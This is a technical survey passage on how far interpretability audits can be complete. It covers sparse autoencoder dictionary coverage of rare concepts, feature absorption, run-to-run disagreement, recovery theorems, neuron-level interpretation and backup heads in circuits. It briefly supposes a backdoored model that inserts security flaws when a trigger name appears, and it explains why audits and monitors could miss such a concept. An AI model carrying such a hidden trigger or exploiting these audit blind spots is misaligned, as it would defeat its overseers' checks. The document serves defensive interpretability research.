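One proposed method uses a small number of exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. With 256 patches per layer, it uses 64 on a sample of neurons spread across the ranking and 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates. It then corrects the estimate for every unpatched neuron by the median error in the sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

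The improvement in average error does little to find misses. Adding the same number to every estimate can't identify one neuron that the gradient badly underestimated, and the median is meant to be insensitive to unusually large errors. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each head's typical error from earlier prompts, which could in principle identify heads that are repeatedly misestimated. But in one setting, a method that learned from estimates of curvature reduced the average error by 11% while recall of the ten most important heads fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

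Exact patches on a random sample of neurons could instead bound the number of misses. If a researcher patches 300 randomly chosen neurons from the untested part of a layer and none has an effect above the cutoff, then at most about 1% of the untested neurons do, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This requires no assumptions about gradients, smoothness or whether effects add up. But in a layer of 14,336 neurons, 1% is about 140 neurons, and the sample does not bound the size of their effects.

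## How large must a dictionary be to hold a rare concept?

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no latent for a concept, sampling, clustering and gradient shortcuts cannot find the concept there. The most detailed evidence on which concepts get a latent comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. It suggests that a concept seen once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, roughly 80 times as many as the study's largest dictionary had.

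### The London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

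To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and found the five most active latents on the last token. They had Claude describe each latent, and a person then judged whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted as a match for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have passed.

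Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing.

The researchers could measure recall here without a full list of the model's features, because the list of boroughs comes from outside the model and the model's answers confirmed that it had learned them all. The figure still depends on the test, which would count a borough as missing if its latent was only the sixth most active or had a poor description.

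### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word names with little ambiguity, and estimated how common each concept was from how often its word appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead, because their names have other meanings.

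Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones nearly never did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was similar in all four categories, and in each dictionary it was slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

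Templeton and colleagues also point out that if a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training text for a dictionary to learn it, the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. The computation is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text, so it grows with the square of the number of latents. The table assumes that 1,000 appearances are enough, a number chosen only for illustration.

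| Concept appears once in | Alive latents for an even chance | Training tokens | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 100 million |

Dead latents increase the required dictionary size further. If 65% of latents died, as in the largest dictionary, a billion alive latents would require about 2.9 billion in total. Each latent has one vector for reading activations and another for rebuilding them. With activations of 4,000 numbers, the dictionary would contain about 23 trillion numbers and cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the share of dead latents, but they think finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

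A 50% chance of holding a concept is also a low standard for an audit. If an auditor cares about 20 concepts, all at the threshold frequency, the dictionary would hold about 10 of them. If the chances were independent, it would have about a one in a million chance of holding all 20.

Nobody knows how many rare concepts a model has. In the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah makes a rough estimate using San Francisco as an example. The dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, which would be more than a billion. Olah compares the missing features to dark matter and suggests they could be the vast majority of features, though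 individually less important.

### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple explanation for the link with frequency. Suppose every feature is either on or off. A feature without a latent adds an error of 1 each time it occurs. A latent removes that error but adds a small sparsity penalty λ. If feature i occurs in a fraction p_i of activations, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

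p_i × (1 − λ)

Representing a feature reduces the training loss most when the feature is common, so the best dictionary with N latents holds the N most common features. Being dangerous does not make a rare feature more likely to be learned.

This explains the order but not the threshold, which depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Templeton and colleagues speculate that concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first. If so, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would reach concepts ten times rarer, as they observed.

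Other models may behave differently. Michaud and colleagues examined two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and ranked the latents by how often they activated. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell roughly as rank^−0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and as rank^−0.57 in one of 32,000. Both curves are flatter than Zipf's law, which gives rank^−1. If concepts followed these curves, a tenfold larger dictionary would reach concepts only about four to five times rarer, and the frequency rule would underestimate the dictionary size needed. But the evidence is weak because latents don't match concepts one to one.

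A larger dictionary may also use its extra latents on concepts it already has. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained small autoencoders on artificial features that also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension.

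Splitting does use up latents in practice. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of the added latents capture useful detail, but not all of the 33 million that the largest dictionary has over the smallest cover new subjects.

### How far the rule can be trusted

The rule comes from dictionaries with 1 to 12 million alive latents, so applying it to one with a billion is a large extrapolation. The count of alive latents is also doubtful for rare concepts, because a latent that activates once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million. The researchers would almost always have counted such a latent as dead.

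The concepts in the study were also unusually easy to count. One can search a corpus for "zirconium", but no such search term exists for the concept of behaving well only during a test. Templeton and colleagues did find latents for deception and biding one's time, both of which are common themes in stories. This shows that abstract concepts can get latents, but not how common they have to be.

Work on other models supports the link with frequency but doesn't test the threshold. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that dictionaries for GPT-2 reconstruct activations more accurately when the preceding words form a common sequence. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents in image models to labelled attributes of birds. None of the four images retrieved through the match for the rare attribute "purple underparts" showed a bird with that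 attribute. A concept may also be missing because of the dictionary's random starting point, which *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found affects which latents a dictionary learns.

A dictionary may still hold information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The boroughs that lack their own latents may be represented the same way. In its July 2024 update, Anthropic found some evidence that several latents jointly represent a broad topic.

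This helps someone monitoring a known danger, who can set an alarm for when two latents are active together. It helps much less with enumerative safety, because twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, and a dangerous concept might need three or more latents to identify it. An auditor could read every label in the dictionary, find nothing alarming, and still miss a concept that the dictionary represents.

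*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how to word such a result carefully. It found latents associated with refusing to answer but none that marked made-up answers. It limits the claim to one dictionary at one place in the model. That dictionary captured only half of the variation in the activations, and the paper adds that "absence of a dictionary feature is not absence of signal".

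### Whose data has to contain the concept?

Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training text. A concept that was rare in one was therefore rare in the other, and we can't tell from the study which rarity mattered.

Training the dictionary on more examples of a rare concept should help if the model has a distinct direction for the concept and the dictionary was trained on too few examples of it. If the concept was too rare in the model's own training data for the model to form that direction, no dictionary will recover it, however the dictionary is trained.

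Later experiments changed the dictionary's training data but not the model. Anthropic's researchers wanted latents specific to biological weapons and found few in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data (*Circuits Updates*, September 2024). In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences. Another important latent concerned the spread of viral particles.

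So the model already had more specific information about the subject than the first dictionary had shown, and the dictionary's training data mattered. The update presents this as an early result and gives no count of the new latents. The result doesn't show that the model's training data is unimportant, because that data may have included plenty about pathogens.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a similar finding by Kissane and colleagues, whose dictionaries had latents for refusing requests when trained on chat data but not when trained on pretraining-style text. The frequency that matters for a dictionary is how often a concept appears in its training data, which can be very different from how often it appears in deployment. A chatbot may refuse requests many times a day, yet refusal can be almost absent from a web corpus. Templeton and colleagues'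 dictionaries had no chat-formatted training data, but some of their latents still worked on chats, including one that seems to represent the AI assistant.

Adding examples of a rare concept takes far fewer resources than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens and the dictionary has 12 million alive latents. If only the dictionary's training data matters, about 80 more appearances per billion tokens would give the concept an even chance of being in the dictionary. Without them, the dictionary would have to be about 80 times as large.

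### Training a dictionary on one subject

A dictionary can also specialise in one subject. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, only in discussions of chemistry, and chemistry makes up one token in 1,000. The concept then appears once in a million tokens of chemistry text. If the frequency rule carries over, a chemistry dictionary needs about a million alive latents, instead of a billion, to have an even chance of holding the concept.

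Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, build such dictionaries from a small set of example texts. They search a large corpus for similar texts, then train an existing general dictionary further on them. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format.

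One test of whether the physics dictionary covered rare concepts used lists of the ten output tokens that each latent most promoted. The physics dictionary's lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from a dictionary that had continued training on general text. This comes closer to measuring recall than most studies do, but a latent can promote a token without representing the concept that the token names.

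Muhamed and colleagues also tested dictionaries as a way to correct a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier had learned to rely on gender because its training examples included only male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy was 24.4% on the group it handled worst. Switching off gender-related latents raised this to 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one. At the same activation cutoff, the specialised dictionary had 908 active latents and the general one had 602.

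When the researchers retrained the classifier after switching off the latents, the advantage almost disappeared, with the specialised dictionary at 89.5% and the general one at 89.0%. Gender is a common concept, so the experiment shows that a specialised dictionary can separate familiar concepts more cleanly, but not that it can find concepts the general dictionary lacks. The researchers also chose which latents to switch off using labelled examples balanced for gender and profession, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

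### Giving rare cases more weight

Even within one subject, training favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues counter this by replacing the average loss with a tilted loss. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

(1/t) × ln[ (e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N ]

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, the tilted loss with t = 1 is about 3.7, and with a very large t it is close to 5. A larger t therefore makes training concentrate more on the examples the dictionary reconstructs worst.

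In a test on a very small language model, the tilted loss reduced errors on rare tokens but slightly increased the average error. In the physics dictionary, it shifted coverage towards rarer tokens. However, the latents became broader, which makes them better for detecting a subject than for precisely controlling it. The method may share a weakness with farthest-point selection, because corrupted text can also be hard to reconstruct.

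### Newer subject dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models entirely on medical questions and answers, about 195,000 examples totaling 50 million tokens. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in activations than Gemma Scope's general dictionaries. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. The latents the paper lists from a general dictionary on the same kind of text include ones for "often" and for forms of "get". These are selected examples, so they don't measure how much the dictionaries differ.

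Training a dictionary only on medical text does little to preserve features from other subjects. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) preserve these features by leaving the general dictionary unchanged and training a second one on its errors. If x is an activation and x̂ is the general dictionary's reconstruction, the second dictionary learns to predict x − x̂ on text from the chosen subject. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

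With 1,024 extra latents for chemistry, the share of variance explained on chemistry text in the model Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 57.1% to 71.6%. On general text it barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.7%. The results for United Nations debates show the cost of retraining the whole dictionary instead:

| Dictionary | Variance explained, UN debates | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 69.3% | 71.9% |
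| General plus 1,024 extra latents | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| General, fully retrained on UN debates | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Koriagin and colleagues also combined extra dictionaries for chemistry, Russian and UN debates, with only a small loss on general text. An auditor could therefore add dictionaries for new subjects over time, although each extra dictionary in this study took a billion tokens of text to train.

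Variance explained is a poor guide to rare concepts, because a concept that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to it. If Michaud and colleagues are right, the 1,024 extra latents would go to the most common features the general dictionary had missed. A more direct test would be to repeat the borough study with chemical compounds, before and after adding the latents.

### Someone has to choose the subject

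All these remedies require an auditor to name a subject before training starts. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss relevant concepts if its example texts are unrepresentative.

An auditor can discover a concept without having thought of it beforehand, as long as the dictionary's training text discusses it. For example, adding text on biological weapons can reveal a latent for helping a virus evade defences. But suppose a developer has trained a model to insert security flaws into code whenever a particular company's name appears. Dictionaries for virology, chemistry and UN debates could be excellent and still have no latent for that trigger. Adding code to the training data might not help either, unless the code happened to include the company's name.

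## Can a dictionary be shown to hold every feature?

The dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always had a latent for common concepts, but a latent can fail to activate on many of the cases it should cover. Two features can also share one latent. Researchers have tried to judge how complete a dictionary is by retraining it and by proving theorems about when training recovers the true features. They have also studied neurons instead of dictionaries, since the number of neurons is known.

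### How common features go missing

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion". If the latents have perpendicular directions g and s, each of length 1, the activation on "lion" is g + s. The two latents can reconstruct it exactly with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2α. If the "lion" latent points along g + s instead, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, which researchers call absorption, where the "starts with L" latent activates on "lake" and "lamp" but not on "lion".

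An auditor reading the labels would see the general concept and count it as covered. A latent for malware could fail on ransomware in the same way, and an alarm attached to it would not go off.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption using first letters, where a word's spelling determines the correct answer. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, absorption was more common when the dictionary was wider or sparser. Enlarging a dictionary to capture rarer concepts can therefore make it miss some instances of common ones.

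The gaps may close again at larger sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of nine sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They followed the latent for the prefix "a" and measured its recall on four two-letter prefixes:

| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
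| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had latents that each combined "a" with one longer prefix, so its general latent missed most of those cases. The largest had room for both the general latent and the specific ones. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest, so it may have come more from the number of active latents allowed than from the dictionary's size.

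Researchers choose the number of active latents before training, usually by trading sparsity against reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that allowing too few can make latents mix features. They built artificial activations from five known features, with two active on average, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the others. A dictionary that could use two active latents learned all five features perfectly. They then started another dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those four latents each took on a negative amount of it. In a real model, a latent for French poetry might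 contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

Researchers cannot detect this from reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a trained dictionary limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher choosing by error would reject it. Every latent in the trained dictionary was affected. Allowing too many active latents did less damage and left many latents correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active latents at which latents overlap least, which gave the correct number in the artificial data. They conclude that most dictionaries in common use have too few active latents.

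Features that always occur together are a harder case. Peng and colleagues imagine someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. If the two never appear apart, the single word "sidewalktree" describes the view as well as two words would, and nothing in the view shows that there are two things. Similarly, if every training text that mentions a certain toxin also mentions its antidote, a dictionary may have one latent for both. An auditor could separate them by adding texts that mention only one, but would first have to suspect that the latent combined the two.

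### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

A dictionary never reconstructs an activation exactly. The error, x − x̂, might consist of many rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this could be true. They took about 247,000 activations from each model, fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 of them, and checked its predictions on the rest.

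The map predicted about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A similar map predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Random noise would not be this predictable, and Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries largely fail to learn whole groups of directions. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

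The part of the error that the map could not predict is more troubling for enumerative safety. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, it stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on this part alone, the reconstructions were less accurate and the latents harder to interpret than when they trained on the predictable part. They think it contains fewer ordinary features that the original dictionary had failed to learn. It still matters, because both parts of the error harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. If the trend continues, an auditor could read every latent in an enormous dictionary and still have no description of something the model uses.

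### Training the dictionary again

If a dictionary held all of a model's features, a second dictionary trained in the same way should hold the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of one dictionary with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, first comparing the vectors that read activations and then the vectors that rebuild them. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both comparisons, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

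Only 42% of the latents were shared. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even after seven more runs on Pythia brought the total to nine dictionaries, about 35% of one dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared latents seem to be real features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

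Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that better design makes dictionaries much more consistent. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and chose the settings that gave the most agreement. With TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, the average cosine similarity of matched pairs reached 0.80. This isn't directly comparable to the 42%, which is the share of latents that match. About 83% of the pairs scored above 0.58, so at most about 83% could pass the 0.7 cutoff. That would still be a large improvement on 42%, although these dictionaries were half the size and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK dictionaries less consistent than the older type trained with the penalty α‖c‖₁, while Song and colleagues found them more consistent.

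Agreement was lowest for the rarest latents. Those that activated fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. An auditor looking for a rare danger would be relying on the latents that change most from run to run.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for dictionaries. Suppose two training runs find 10,000 features each and share 3,000. The second run found 30% of the features in the first. If it found 30% of all features, then its 10,000 are 30% of the total, which gives

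10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000 ≈ 33,000

Together the runs found 17,000 different features, so about 16,000 remain unseen.

This capture-recapture estimate requires that every feature be equally likely to be found in a given run, and that the two runs be independent. Common features break that requirement because both runs find them. Suppose the model has 2,000 common features, which every run finds, and 64,000 rare ones, each with a one in eight chance of being found in each run. Each run finds 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 features, and the two share 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. The estimate is again 33,000, but the true total is 66,000.

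Spurious features push the estimate the other way. Suppose 4,000 of the latents in each run come from the random initialization and correspond to nothing in the model. They rarely match across runs, so they add to each run's count but add little to the overlap. Each run then has 6,000 real features, 3,000 of them shared, which gives an estimated total of 12,000. Two runs that divide the same concept differently have a similar effect.

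Both problems appear in the real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine runs were the ones that activated most often, and that the rarest tended to appear in only one run. Unshared latents also had worse descriptions on average, as one would expect if some were spurious. But a good description doesn't rule out a spurious latent. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

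The equal-chance assumption also doesn't fit the nine runs. If every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, about 1.3% of latents (0.58⁸) would appear in none of the other eight. The observed figure was 35%. If dictionaries sampled a fixed list of features, larger dictionaries should also share a larger fraction of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found that this fraction fell when they enlarged both dictionaries, so the estimated total would grow faster than the dictionaries themselves. The runs therefore aren't equal-chance samples from a fixed list, and neither 33,000 nor any similar estimate can serve as an upper limit on the number of features.

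### When theory guarantees recovery

Under strict conditions, mathematics can guarantee that a dictionary is the right one. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem about sparse sums. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and a dictionary of the right length copies a sufficiently varied set of activations perfectly, using at most k latents for each. Then the dictionary must contain exactly the true features, apart from their order and scale. These are the conditions and how they fare in a language model:

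| Condition | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Each activation contains at most k features, for a known k | Nobody knows k, and it probably varies between tokens |
| The dictionary has as many entries as there are features | Nobody knows the number of features |
| The copy is exact | Fails in every dictionary, as the unexplained remainder shows |
| No two different sums of k features give the same activation | Nobody can check this without knowing the features |
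| The data contain a rich enough set of combinations | Fails where features always occur together |

The last condition is extraordinarily demanding as stated. For a dictionary of length d, the theorem uses a special set of

k × (number of ways to choose k entries from d)²

examples. With 16,384 latents, 32 of them active, that is about 10²⁰⁰ examples, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem shows that this many examples are enough, not that they are necessary. In a small test with 16 features, three of them active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 to recover the features almost perfectly.

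The theorem also applies only to a dictionary that already fits perfectly, and training may never reach one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to the many different solutions that training can settle on.

### Tests with known features

In that small test, the TopK dictionary's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for the older type. Song and colleagues had given the dictionary the right length and the right number of active latents, which nobody can do for a real model, and they then tried the wrong length.

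With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true features was 0.95 but agreement between runs was 0.77. The dictionaries had recovered the features, but their spare latents differed between runs. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that features are missing.

With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the true features was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. The similarity score overstates coverage because it compares the 80 latents with the 80 features they match best and leaves out the other 720. Even a perfect score of 1.00 would mean a recall of 10%. High agreement doesn't show full coverage either, because two runs can agree completely on the common features and both miss all the rest.

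Song and colleagues also made some groups of features more common than others. The common groups received more than their share of latents. The number of latents in a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group a tenth as common as another received only about 4% as many.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues give a guarantee for dictionaries that are too short, which is the realistic case. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features, which they call atomic, and that exactly K are active on each input. They prove that a dictionary with m latents recovers a feature if

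frequency of the feature ≥ C × (combined frequency of all features after the m most common)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's length. The dictionary must use K active latents and have an error close to the lowest possible, and each feature must sometimes occur without each of the others. A separate theorem covers families such as "pet", "dog" and "cat", where the general feature is present whenever a specific one is. As the dictionary grows, less is left out, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

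How far the guarantee extends depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. Suppose the nth most common feature is 1/n² as common as the first, and take C to be 1 for simplicity. A dictionary with a million latents is then guaranteed to hold only the 1,000 most common features. If frequencies instead fall as 1/n (Zipf's law) and the model has ten times as many features as the dictionary has latents, the features left out are together 2.3 times as common as the single most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and in their simulations dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. But a guarantee of this form is of little use for a rare dangerous feature, because it would cover that feature only if all the features left out of the dictionary were, in total, about as rare as that one.

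The theory's predictions were also tested on two embedding models, using dictionaries trained on up to 90 million texts. If atomic features exist, the common ones should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share features. Between 26% and 59% of their latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

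This is good evidence that dictionaries find something stable, and it counts against the view that their contents are mostly arbitrary. It is little evidence that a dictionary holds every feature. About 2,900 latents persisted, which is around 2% of the size of the largest dictionary, and the more common latents were more likely to persist. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the predictions on a chatbot's internal activations, where an auditor would need them to hold.

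### Listing the neurons instead

Unlike a dictionary, a list of a model's neurons is certain to be complete. This helps only if people can understand what the neurons do.

Cammarata argues that neurons can mostly be understood. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, about 90% of units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one examines. If the same shares held for the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, each counted as two units, 18,000 to 35,000 units would still have no explanation. An auditor would at least know which units they were, which is a great improvement on a dictionary that has no entries for the features it misses.

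Part of Cammarata's case is that neurons with several roles often turn out to have developed them from a single role. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also cites InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. Smaller versions of the network used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. For an audit, this means a rare concept may have no neuron of its own and exist only as part of a broader concept.

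In their technical companion, Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, an average over ordinary text could hide the complete loss of a rare behaviour, so this result does not show that an auditor can safely ignore weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions of neurons to write texts that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This helps an auditor test inputs that a very large sample did not contain.

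Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of only what activates it. Each neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, and they find that this vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An auditor could therefore list every neuron's vector without running any text through the model, and no rare input could introduce a new one. The auditor would still need inputs to learn when each neuron adds its vector, and would need a separate list for the attention heads.

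### Concepts spread over many neurons

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a dangerous capability might depend on several of them together. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher who starts from the fact can see how the model recalls it. Starting from the neurons is harder because each one can look harmless by itself. In a biology model, an auditor might find separate neurons for viruses, immune responses and genetic changes, and would have to recognise that together they help someone design a pathogen. As with latents, there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

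A model can use a large group of neurons at once. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore take more work to interpret even if their individual neurons are clearer.

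Practical tests suggest a similar limit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, possibly because a classifier can combine evidence from many places in the model.

Cammarata doubts that models store concepts in arbitrary combinations of neurons. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this example, now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. If this holds generally, any concept spread over many neurons is made of parts that a person can understand, although someone still has to put them together.

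Other researchers still regard neurons as mixtures. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be tangled, because features communicate through a space with far fewer dimensions than there are features. This creates strong connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected that these were harmless side effects of having too few dimensions. But from that sample alone, an auditor couldn't tell a harmless connection from one that the model uses only when a rare trigger appears.

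## Can a circuit search be proved complete?

Circuit searches usually look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour by removing parts for as long as the behaviour survives. The resulting circuit may reproduce the behaviour but leave out other parts that can also produce it. An auditor who disabled such a circuit could find that the model still had the capability.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Most searches are designed to find a small, faithful circuit, but neither property implies completeness.

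### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". It identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

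They scored performance by how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The full model scored 3.56. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

To check for missing name movers, Wang and colleagues also knocked out the three known ones together. The score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect and named them backup name movers. Before the knockout, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

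Patching one head at a time can miss such backups, and so can setting a statistical limit on each component's separate effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They left open whether other behaviours have backups too.

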